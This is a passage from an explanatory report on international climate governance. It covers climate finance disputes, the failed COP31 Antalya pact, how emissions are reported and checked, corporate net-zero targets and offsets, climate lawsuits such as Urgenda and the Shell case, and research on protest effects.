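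Many recipients don't accept those figures, because governments never agreed on what counts. Loans made up over two-thirds of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts them at full value even though borrowers have to repay them. Oxfam, which counts only the benefit to the borrower and leaves out projects with little connection to the climate, put the real value for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. Reuters found in 2023 that Italy had reported money for chocolate and ice cream shops in Asia as climate finance, and Japan had reported a loan for a coal plant in Bangladesh. Oxfam's method is stricter than anything governments promised in 2009, but it accounts for repayment, which a country has to consider when deciding whether it can afford a sea wall.

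In 2024, COP29 set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. After the conference president declared the goal adopted, India's delegate called it an "optical illusion". Governments can also count all the climate lending of development banks toward the new goal, so they can meet part of it without spending more themselves. A draft at COP31 put developing countries' needs at $455 billion to $584 billion a year, according to Down To Earth.

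Funding for adaptation, such as flood defences and drought-resistant crops, has a vaguer goal. COP30 called for efforts to triple this funding by 2035 but did not set a baseline. OGN, an oil and gas trade paper, reported that the poorest countries had wanted $120 billion a year by 2030. This is three times the $40 billion that rich countries had promised for 2025. If the baseline is what rich countries actually paid, the goal is below $120 billion.

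*Loss and damage* means harm that a country can't adapt to, such as a village lost to the sea. Rich countries resisted paying for it for decades because they feared legal claims for compensation, and agreed to a fund only in 2022. By late 2025 they had pledged nearly $800 million and paid in about half. At COP31 the fund reported 176 requests from 119 countries, totaling $2.8 billion, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. The fund had set aside $250 million for its first round of grants, less than a tenth of that amount. The requests are also small compared with the damage. Nepal asked for $20 million after floods in 2026, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calculates that this would cover 0.7% of the cost.

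### The Antalya text

COP31 was due to end on Friday 20 November 2026. Most delegates had to wait until the early hours of Sunday for a new version of the main agreement, the Antalya Pact. It consisted of two decisions, one under the UNFCCC and a longer one under the Paris Agreement.

The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C. It set goals for 2035 of supplying 35% of the world's final energy as electricity and capturing carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes. It repeated the promise to triple adaptation funding, again without stating the amount to be tripled. It addressed fossil fuels by referring to the whole of the COP28 decision from Dubai, without using the words "fossil fuels".

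Objectors included the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, said it would not endorse a pact that failed to mention the main cause of climate change. Some objectors also feared that oil companies would use the passage on carbon capture to justify producing more. Kurum told the closing session that delegates had not adopted the text because there was no consensus, according to 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*.

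The pact would not have legally required anyone to cut emissions, and its failure did not undo any earlier agreements. Governments also adopted 46 other decisions, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. These included making the Adaptation Fund, which Kyoto's members had set up, serve the Paris Agreement alone. A programme on helping workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels will now run until 2029, but delegates couldn't agree on how a new mechanism for the same purpose should work. Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a decision on the programme for cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth (2026). Under the draft rules, unfinished business, including an item on how the UNFCCC makes decisions, goes automatically to the next COP, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

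### Whose fault was it?

The obvious explanation is opposition from oil producers. Vasilopoulos reported that Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of naming fossil fuels. According to *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026), Bowen said afterwards that the Saudis had insisted "these words must be out".

Sources among Bowen's partners in the Turkish presidency, however, said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then raised objections over trade. The two accounts may describe the same offer, since a text can cite the Dubai decision without repeating its wording on fossil fuels. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, also blamed the EU and said producers had been willing to accept the final text.

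In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that the EU threatened to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely largely on unnamed sources. Their most useful evidence is that many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite disliking it. They also say that the EU claimed 130 countries supported including a road map away from fossil fuels, and that several blocs soon contradicted this.

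Other critics blame rich countries for offering so little money. Governments pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund at COP31, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Some campaigners called the EU's stand on fossil fuels a "smokescreen" for this. But the lack of money can't have stopped the pact, because many of the countries that complained about it would have accepted the text. It probably did lose the EU allies, since poor countries had little reason to risk the whole agreement for the EU's wording when the EU was offering them no figure for adaptation.

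The producers vetoed any mention of fossil fuels in the draft, and the EU and its allies refused to adopt it without one. A year earlier, the final text of COP30 in Belém hadn't mentioned fossil fuels either, but the disappointed countries let it pass.

### Would a vote have helped?

After the Antalya conference, Al Gore and other critics called for reform of the COPs. Panama had asked there for a way to replace consensus with a simple majority. Depledge argues that governments have weakened, postponed or abandoned countless decisions because of a handful of objections. Even the threat of a vote can help. In 2012 a South African diplomat threatened a vote to settle a dispute over who should chair the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and the rivals eventually agreed to share the post.

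The numbers from Antalya are less encouraging for reformers. If all 196 countries at the conference had voted under the two-thirds rule, a text would have needed 131 votes. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported its road map, while its critics counted over 100 that did not. Only about 35 countries, including the EU's 27 members, were known to oppose the final draft, and blocking it would have taken 66. A vote might therefore have broken the deadlock by adopting the text that Panama and the EU found unacceptable. A simple-majority rule would have made that even more likely.

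Indu Murthy, an Indian climate researcher, raised a more basic objection to majority voting in the National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*: a majority can't force the minority to cut emissions, and countries that keep losing votes may leave. This is a strong argument against voting on a new treaty, which a country can refuse to ratify, but a weaker one against voting on agendas, work programmes and reports, where one government's objection can waste a year of everyone else's time. Vihma's *Climate of Consensus* similarly concludes that general majority voting isn't politically viable, but that voting on a limited set of issues might be useful.

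### Acting without consensus

Some governments have stopped waiting for every country to agree. When fossil fuel producers kept a road map for moving away from those fuels out of the COP30 decision, Brazil's presidency promised to write one outside the formal talks. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate conference on the subject in April 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*. At COP31 in Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to the failed pact's target of raising electricity's share of energy use from 23% to 35%. Another 24 backed a plan to cut the energy that buildings use per square metre by a quarter, as Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla* reports.

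Ana Toni, the chief executive of COP30, pointed out that governments don't need consensus to carry out what they have already agreed. Countries that import oil don't need Saudi Arabia's permission to buy less of it, and a group of willing countries can agree on more detailed plans than a COP can.

But these coalitions are voluntary and can't penalise a member that does nothing. The Global Methane Pledge, which the EU and the United States launched in 2021, has around 160 participants and aims to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. China, India and Russia never joined, and UNEP found in 2025 that emissions were still rising. Coalitions also can't replace the COP on finance, because the countries that need the money can't raise it by agreeing among themselves.

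## Who checks what countries and companies report?

Neither the Paris Agreement nor the voluntary coalitions formed alongside the COPs can penalise a member for missing its target. They rely on publicity, which only works if outsiders can find out what a country or company has emitted. Countries and companies estimate their own emissions, mostly without measuring any gas, and few of the people who check these estimates measure gas either.

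### How a country adds up its emissions

A national inventory is a yearly estimate of all the greenhouse gases a country emits and absorbs. Nobody can put a meter on every chimney, car and cow, so officials multiply:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is the amount of something people did, such as tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of activity releases. The IPCC publishes methods at three levels of detail, called tiers. Tier 1 uses the IPCC's default factors, tier 2 uses factors specific to the country, and tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual sites. The reporting rules under Paris, in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), tell countries to try to use the recommended tier for their largest sources. A country that lacks the resources to do this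 may use tier 1 if it explains why.

If a country mines a million tonnes of ordinary hard coal underground and burns it in power stations, the burning emits 2.44 million tonnes of CO2 by the IPCC's default factors, which are 25.8 gigajoules of energy per tonne of coal and 94.6 kg of CO2 per gigajoule. Mining the coal also releases methane from the seam. At the default of 18 cubic metres per tonne of coal and 0.67 kg per cubic metre, that adds 12,060 tonnes of methane.

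To add methane and CO2 emissions together, officials convert methane into *CO2 equivalents*. (AI risk has no such common unit.) They multiply the tonnes of methane by its global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of it traps over a set period compared with a tonne of CO2. Methane traps far more heat than CO2 but doesn't last as long, so its global warming potential is lower over longer periods. The IPCC's fifth assessment put it at 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years.

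| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 100-year factor | 20-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from burning the coal | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Methane from mining it | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Total | 2.78 | 3.45 |
| Methane's share | 12% | 29% |

Paris members must use the 100-year factor, though they can report other measures beside it. The choice of period depends on how much one cares about warming in the next few decades, so it can't be settled by science. The 20-year factor makes fixing leaks look more urgent. It also lets a country offset more CO2, which accumulates, by cutting a gas that would soon have broken down anyway.

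The default factor for mining is a bigger source of error. It ranges from 10 cubic metres per tonne for shallow mines to 25 for deep ones, so the same coal could have released between 6,700 and 16,750 tonnes of methane. The figure for burning coal is much more reliable, because coal's carbon content varies less and companies keep records of what they sell. Countries are also supposed to check that figure against a second estimate, based on how much fuel they produced, imported and exported.

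### What reviewers may not say

Countries' first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. The UNFCCC secretariat assigns each report to a team of government-nominated experts, with one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team sends the country questions, spends a week reviewing the report and drafts recommendations wherever the country has broken a binding rule. The country can comment before the secretariat publishes the result. The whole process should take no more than a year. The first review normally includes a visit to the country, but developing countries can choose to have the experts work remotely, as they did for China's report in September 2025, according to the secretariat's newsletter for reviewers (2025).

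The reviewers check whether the inventory follows the rules and consider the country's progress toward its target. They are not allowed to judge whether the target or the country's efforts to meet it are adequate. They also cannot question a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility under the rules because it lacks capacity. VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu* reports that 47 of 66 developing countries had used such flexibility.

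The ban on judging targets follows from the terms of the Paris Agreement. Countries joined because each could choose its own target, and a reviewer who could call one too low would in effect be renegotiating it. China had already resisted outside verification at Copenhagen. Judging targets would also require deciding each country's fair share of the effort, which governments have disputed since 1992 and technical reviewers are in no position to settle. The drawback is that a country with a very weak target can get an excellent review. Private groups such as Climate Action Tracker rate targets, but their ratings have no official standing.

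By 27 February 2025, 105 parties had filed their first biennial transparency reports, and all 90 missing reports were from developing countries (Pingault and Martius 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). The poorest countries and small islands can file when they choose, but India can't, and its environment minister was still promising a first report in November 2025 (Down To Earth, *India to file revised NDCs and first transparency report on time*). By October 2026, 137 parties had filed.

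The Paris compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing pledges and reports, and wrote to the governments concerned. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) says that 75 new pledges and 13 compulsory reports arrived between October 2025 and the committee's March 2026 meeting. The letters may have helped, but COP30, held during those months, also gave governments a reason to submit a pledge. In July 2026, 45 countries still hadn't submitted a new pledge, and 14 hadn't supplied all their compulsory reports.

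After the expert review, governments can question one another. At the June 2026 session, 37 countries presented their reports and 25 parties asked 148 questions, an average of four per presenting country, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Another 108 countries would still be waiting to present after COP31.

The process is also slow. The first reports covered 2020 to 2022, WAM notes. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, experts had completed 50 reviews by the end of 2025 and scheduled just over 30 for the first half of 2026. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, which means many governments will have to write their second before they can learn much from the review of their first.

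Reporting has had more effect inside governments. In the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries said the new rules had improved coordination between ministries or the tracking of their targets. More than 20 also said they relied heavily on international consultants, and a small team can lose its expertise when one or two people leave. These are governments' own accounts, and some were asking for more money, but a ministry can't plan emissions cuts without knowing where the emissions come from.

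### What aircraft and satellites found

The expert teams check calculations, but scientists who measured methane directly have often found much more of it than inventories reported. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues published an analysis of nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six American oil and gas regions. They found that about 3% of the gas produced was escaping, roughly three times the US government's estimate. The rate varied from under 1% in one region to over 9% in another.

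The error comes largely from the emission factors. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites released more than half of the methane from well sites. An official who measures a few dozen sites and applies their average to the rest will probably miss the rare one with a stuck valve. Other countries' figures have similar problems. In 2022 the International Energy Agency estimated that methane emissions from the world's energy sector were about 70% higher than governments had reported.

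Satellites can now find the largest methane leaks, and UNEP uses them to alert governments and companies. By October 2025 it had sent about 3,500 alerts. The response rate had risen from 1% a year earlier but was still only 12%. Some leaks did stop, including one at an Algerian oil site that had been releasing methane since 1999. Most of these satellites detect only large plumes, and clouds can block their view, so a country that has received no alerts may still have leaks.

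The clearest success in checking reports against measurements of the air involved CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam factories using the gas. China cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen sharply. Any increase was suspicious because CFC-11 has no natural sources and producing it was illegal. CO2 emissions are harder to check this way because the gas comes from almost everywhere, and plants absorb and release far more of it each year than people emit.

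### Forests and the missing billions of tonnes

National inventories and scientific estimates disagree most over forests, but this doesn't mean governments are cheating. Giacomo Grassi and colleagues found in 2023 that national inventories and global models differed by about 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2000 to 2020, more than the United States emits.

Extra CO2 in the air makes trees grow faster. Global models treat this growth as natural and count only the effects of what people do directly, such as felling and replanting. Inventories count all the carbon absorbed on "managed" land, and each government decides which land it manages. If a country's managed forests absorb 100 million tonnes a year, 20 million because of replanting and 80 million because of faster growth, its inventory records 100 million and the models record 20 million. When Grassi and colleagues adjusted for the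 difference in definitions, most of the gap disappeared.

The choice still affects targets. If that country burns fuel that emits 100 million tonnes, it can declare net zero. But scientists already assume that forests will absorb 80 million of those tonnes when they calculate carbon budgets, so the country is counting them a second time. Matthew Gidden and colleagues calculated in 2023 that under the inventories' definitions the world would have to reach net-zero CO2 up to five years earlier to meet the same temperature goal.

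### What companies count and promise

Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. For an oil company, scope 1 covers emissions from its own refineries and vehicles, scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain, including the petrol its customers burn. Scope 3 is usually by far the largest and the least certain. NewClimate Institute, a German research group, notes that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from one year to the next, because its business model and market share change.

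Scope 2 figures can mislead too. A company can report zero emissions from its electricity by buying certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway. Anders Bjørn and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 42% of the scope 2 cuts companies had promised under science-based targets would not happen in reality if companies kept using certificates as they had been.

About 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026). A company that makes a net-zero pledge promises that by a given year it will emit no more than it removes or pays others to remove. Unless it adopts an outside standard, the company mostly decides for itself which emissions scopes to include and how much to rely on offsets.

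The best-known standard is that of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which environmental groups and the UN Global Compact helped to found in 2015. Under the rules it published in 2021, a typical company has to:

- cut scopes 1 and 2 by about 42% over ten years, in line with 1.5 °C;
- set a target covering at least two-thirds of scope 3, if scope 3 is 40% or more of its total;
- for net zero, cut all three scopes by about 90% by 2050 and remove the rest from the air.

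Under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), companies can't count offsets toward their emissions cuts. In 2024 SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, as removed because the companies hadn't submitted full targets in time. But SBTi validates only the target, so a company can have its target approved and then miss it. NewClimate Institute criticizes the system for rewarding ambition over action.

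### The targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them and 320 (31%) never disclosed the result. Finnair was one of the firms that didn't disclose. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention the target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

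Some firms replaced their dropped target with a more ambitious one, so not every dropped target was a failure. Of the dropped targets whose outcome the researchers could calculate from published emissions, 63% would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320, about 28% of the firms fell short. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, which probably made some targets easier to meet.

Firms faced almost no consequences for missing a target. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage, although firms had gained better ratings and coverage when they announced the targets. The media reported only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure themselves. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 4–6% relative to what the market would predict around the time of the articles. Two cases are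 weak evidence, but they suggest that a firm which expects to miss its target does better not to disclose it.

### Forest offsets

Many companies have met part of their pledges by buying offsets, often from projects that protect tropical forest. A project earns credits for the difference between the deforestation its developers predicted and the deforestation that occurred, so developers have the same incentive to exaggerate as under Kyoto's project credits. In 2023 Thales West and colleagues compared 26 such projects with similar unprotected forests. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Where the researchers could check the credits, only about 6% represented real cuts in emissions.

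Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had earlier studied 40 projects and found more favorable results, with 47% less deforestation than in comparable forests. Both findings can be right, because a project may save some trees and still sell many times more credits than it should if its developers predicted that the whole forest would soon be gone.

Newspapers publicised findings like these in early 2023, and buyers reacted. The voluntary market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to roughly a third of that in 2023. Verra, the largest registry, began replacing developers' predictions with regional ones. Since 27 September 2026, EU law has also banned companies from calling a product carbon neutral on the basis of offsets.

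### The banks' alliance

Banks that joined the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021, promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The alliance made its guidance on targets more flexible in April 2025, but banks kept leaving and the remaining members voted to close it, a decision announced on 3 October, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). A similar group for asset managers survived by dropping the requirement to commit to net zero by 2050, according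 to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

This may have done little harm to the climate. In 2024, Parinitha Sastry and colleagues studied European bank lending and found that banks with climate commitments treated polluting borrowers about the same as other banks did. The committed banks' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets.

### When checking changes behaviour

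Checks have worked best when a bad result costs money. A factory in the EU's carbon market pays a fine of more than €100 for every tonne of audited emissions it has no permit for. Ukraine fixed its emissions inventory after a Kyoto Protocol review led to the country's suspension from emissions trading. Reviews under the Paris Agreement can't lead to fines or suspensions, and so far they have mainly produced documents, along with better statistics in some ministries.

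Publicity can push companies to cut emissions, even without a penalty, if they can't avoid it. Britain made listed companies publish their emissions from 2013, and Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that those companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. But Jiang and colleagues found that firms in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure were more likely to let their 2020 targets disappear. The results are consistent because a company can quietly drop a target it set for itself, but not a figure it must publish every year by law.

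## What have courts and protest achieved?

A government can miss its Paris target, and a company can drop its own, with little penalty. Some campaigners have therefore asked judges to order emissions cuts, while others have marched, walked out of school or blocked roads. Lawsuits have made a few governments raise their targets and have stopped some fossil fuel projects, but nobody has measured an effect on world emissions. Protest has made people slightly more concerned about the climate, but its effect on policy is much less clear.

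### Ways to sue

Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries up to the end of 2025, with 2,078 of them in the United States. Most claimants use one of these routes:

- **Rights claims against states.** Claimants argue that a weak climate policy endangers their lives or homes, which the state has a duty to protect under its constitution or a human rights treaty.
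- **Claims against companies for their emissions.** Claimants rely on the ordinary law of negligence and nuisance. Some want damages and others want an order to cut emissions.
- **Challenges to permits.** Claimants argue that officials approved a project without properly considering its effect on the climate. If they win, the officials have to decide again, and they can still say yes.
- **Misleading claims.** Consumers or investors argue that a company's green advertising is false. They don't have to connect the company to any flood or heatwave, which helps to explain why these cases succeed most often.

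| Type of case | Filed 2015–2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Against a government's overall climate policy | At least 163 | 49 reached a top court, and 18 of those favoured climate action |
| Damages from companies for global warming | At least 43 | No final win |
| Orders for companies to cut emissions | At least 25 | No final win |
| Misleading claims | At least 226 | Claimants won over 65% of decided cases |

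Challenges to permits and similar decisions are the largest group, with more than 100 new ones in 2025. Setzer and Higham found that 215 government cases of all kinds had reached a top court since 2015, and that more than half of the outcomes favoured climate action. Challenges to a government's whole policy succeeded only 37% of the time, so the other cases must have done better. Judges seem more willing to check how an official made one decision than to tell a government what its target should be.

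Courts dismissed most of the early claims against companies without considering the evidence, in some cases because they thought climate policy was for legislatures to decide. That is changing. Setzer and Higham examined 30 claims for damages or emissions cuts that had a significant ruling on admissibility after 2020, and courts let half go ahead. Claimants whose cases go ahead still have to prove the facts. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German energy company RWE for about €17,000, which was 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, because a study had attributed that share of industrial emissions to RWE. In May 2025 a German court dismissed the claim because the risk of a flood reaching his house was too small, but it accepted that such a claim could succeed in principle. Pakistani farmers have since sued RWE and a cement company over floods that have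 already happened, so they won't have to prove a future risk.

### The Dutch government's 25%

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government on behalf of 886 citizens. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. EU law required only 20%, according to IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules*. The government lost both of its appeals.

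The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) based its decision on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, the usual excuse for free riding. The court replied that each country is responsible for its own part.

The 25% figure came from the IPCC's fourth assessment. ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda* explains that the assessment gave a range of 25–40% for industrialised countries' emissions cuts if warming was to stay below 2 °C. The court chose the lowest number in that range. The IPCC had not recommended the range, which appears in a chapter rather than in the summary that governments approve line by line, and which depends on how the cuts are divided between rich and poor countries. But the Netherlands and other governments had repeatedly cited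 it in climate negotiations, so the state could hardly call it arbitrary.

Dutch emissions were about 18% below their 1990 level in 2019 and about 25% below it in 2020, so the government complied. The pandemic and a mild winter caused much of the drop. The reduction then fell back below 25%, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, though emissions fell again in 2022 when gas became expensive. The case also put pressure on the government to reduce coal use. The government closed one coal power station early and capped output at the others from 2022, but lifted the cap within six months because Russia was cutting gas supplies. Even the closure reduced emissions by less than it seems, because other emitters in the EU's carbon market could use the allowances the station no longer needed.

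### The Swiss seniors

An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their country's climate policy left them exposed to heatwaves, which are especially dangerous at their age. Swiss courts refused to consider the case, so the women went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In April 2024 the court ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the association's right to respect for private and family life. It said governments must work out a national carbon budget or an equivalent, and set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

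The judges treated the IPCC's findings as facts, which the Swiss government had not disputed. They also cited an estimate of what a Swiss carbon budget might be. The IPCC's world budget from 2020 was 400 billion tonnes of CO2 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's people:

400 billion × 0.0011 = 440 million tonnes

Under its plans at the time, Switzerland would have used up its equal per-person share of the remaining carbon budget by about 2033. Equal shares per person are generous to a rich country because they leave out what it emitted before 2020. The court let Switzerland choose its own method.

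In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. Voters had approved a net-zero law in 2023, and parliament had passed new measures for 2030 a few weeks before the ruling, so the country's main climate laws can't be credited to the judgment. So far the case has influenced other courts more than Swiss policy. In January 2026 a court in The Hague relied on it to find that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire, and ordered a plan to protect them. The Dutch government has appealed.

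### Shell's 45%

In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, including those from customers burning its fuel. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, brought the case. The 45% figure again came from the IPCC, which had found that global CO2 emissions needed to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

A world average doesn't determine how much any one company should cut. If Shell sells gas to a factory that would otherwise burn coal, Shell's emissions rise and the world's fall. In November 2024 an appeal court cancelled the order, partly for this reason. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judges agreed Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but could not set a percentage. They also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would work, because Shell could stop reselling other producers'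 fuel and another trader would sell it instead.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it in May 2026, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in mid-2027. In April 2026 the group filed a second suit, against Shell's plans to produce more gas, according to NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026). The appeal court had remarked that new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty. A court doesn't need to settle on a percentage for emissions cuts to rule on whether Shell may open a field, although the new suit also asks for cuts after 2030.

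There is little sign that the 2021 order changed Shell's main business. In March 2024, while the order was still in force, the company weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells. After the appeal, its chief executive said Shell was making good progress towards halving the emissions from its operations by 2030 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). That goal excludes emissions from its customers, which make up more than nine-tenths of Shell's total.

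### The world court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion that Vanuatu and a group of Pacific law students had campaigned for. The judges unanimously found that states have legal duties to cut emissions, to act in line with science and fairness, and to regulate private companies. Some of these duties come from customary law, which binds even countries that have left the climate treaties or never joined them. A state that fails to control fossil fuel production or subsidies may be breaking the law, and could owe compensation to a country that proves a direct enough link between the breach and its losses.

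The judges met IPCC scientists before the hearings and treated the panel's reports as the best available science. Governments had approved the reports' summaries, so it was hard for their lawyers to object.

The opinion isn't binding. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed it by 141 votes to eight, with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the eight. Judges in Brazil and Europe have cited it, though Setzer and Higham note that the judges have mostly used it to support conclusions they had already reached under domestic or regional law. Any effect on emissions would be too recent to detect.

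### Projects, laws and share prices

The clearest physical effects have come from permit cases. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Finch v Surrey County Council* that officials could not approve an oil well without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Drilling there stopped, several other projects lost their permission, and developers abandoned a coal mine in Cumbria. But the ruling only requires officials to assess the emissions, so a government can still approve a field afterwards. If it refuses, buyers may get their oil elsewhere.

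Rights cases have mainly changed laws. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law put too much of the burden on the young, and within months parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%. A higher target cuts emissions only if governments adopt policies to meet it. Investors also react to lawsuits against companies, but Misato Sato and colleagues found in 2024 that a new case or an unfavourable ruling lowered a company's share price by only about 0.4% on average, which is too little to make an oil company change its business.

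### Suing to stop climate policy

Opponents of climate policy also use the courts. Setzer, Higham and Chan's *Global Trends Summary* (2026) classifies 81% of the 249 cases filed in 2025 as supporting climate action and about 12%, or 31 cases, as trying to delay or undo it. Only four of the 31 were outside the United States. Eco-Business' *Climate change in court* (2025) puts the share of opposing cases at 27% for 2024, but that figure also includes suits over how governments carry out climate policy, so the two figures don't show that the share fell.

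The Trump administration has sued New York and Vermont over laws that make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. Lawsuits against climate action can succeed without a ruling. In February 2026 the fund manager Vanguard, which denied wrongdoing, settled a case brought by 13 Republican state attorneys general by paying $29.5 million and agreeing to withdraw its US businesses from climate coalitions.

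Environmental groups now spend much of their effort in court defending existing rules. Such cases made up about 20% of US climate cases filed in 2025, compared with 13% during Trump's first term, according to LSE (2026). Some politicians want to stop damages claims. New Zealand's government has announced a law to shield companies from climate liability, and members of the US Congress have proposed a similar one.

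### Marches, school strikes and blockades

Mass marches are legal and mostly peaceful, and they show politicians how many people care. The largest early march drew more than 300,000 people in New York in 2014. Janet Swim and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 Americans who took part in neither of two marches in 2017, some before the marches and others afterwards. Those surveyed afterwards were more confident that people could work together on the climate, but this is weak evidence because the two groups were made up of different people.

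Greta Thunberg began the school strikes alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Organisers counted more than seven million people at strikes and marches worldwide in one week of September 2019. In Germany, Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each district had taken part. The Green party's vote rose more where strike participation was higher, apparently in part because children influenced their parents.

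Disruptive protesters break the law on purpose to get attention. Extinction Rebellion blocked bridges and junctions in London for 11 days in April 2019, and police arrested more than 1,000 people. Later groups, such as Just Stop Oil in Britain and Last Generation in Germany, glued themselves to roads and threw soup at the glass over famous paintings.

The best evidence on how protests affect public opinion covers both lawful and disruptive ones. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared 24,535 responses to a German survey from the days before and after protests. The share of people concerned about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and they found no group whose concern had clearly fallen.

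### The radical flank effect

Extreme protesters can change how people see the moderates in the same movement, which sociologists call the *radical flank effect*. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison and gain support, and negative if the whole movement's reputation suffers.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about a second group, whose tactics were either peaceful or extreme, such as damaging property, and whose demands were either modest or extreme. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Extreme demands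 did not have this effect. The participants only read a short text, though, and didn't experience any of the disruption themselves.

In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied the effect of a real protest. Over four days in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. The pollster YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part in it, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

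That fits the experiments but doesn't prove the blockade caused the rise. The whole country saw the news, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. COP27 also opened the day before the action began, and people who started following climate news that week would have heard more about both. Ostarek worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest to help movements, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the answer would be valuable.

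### Backlash

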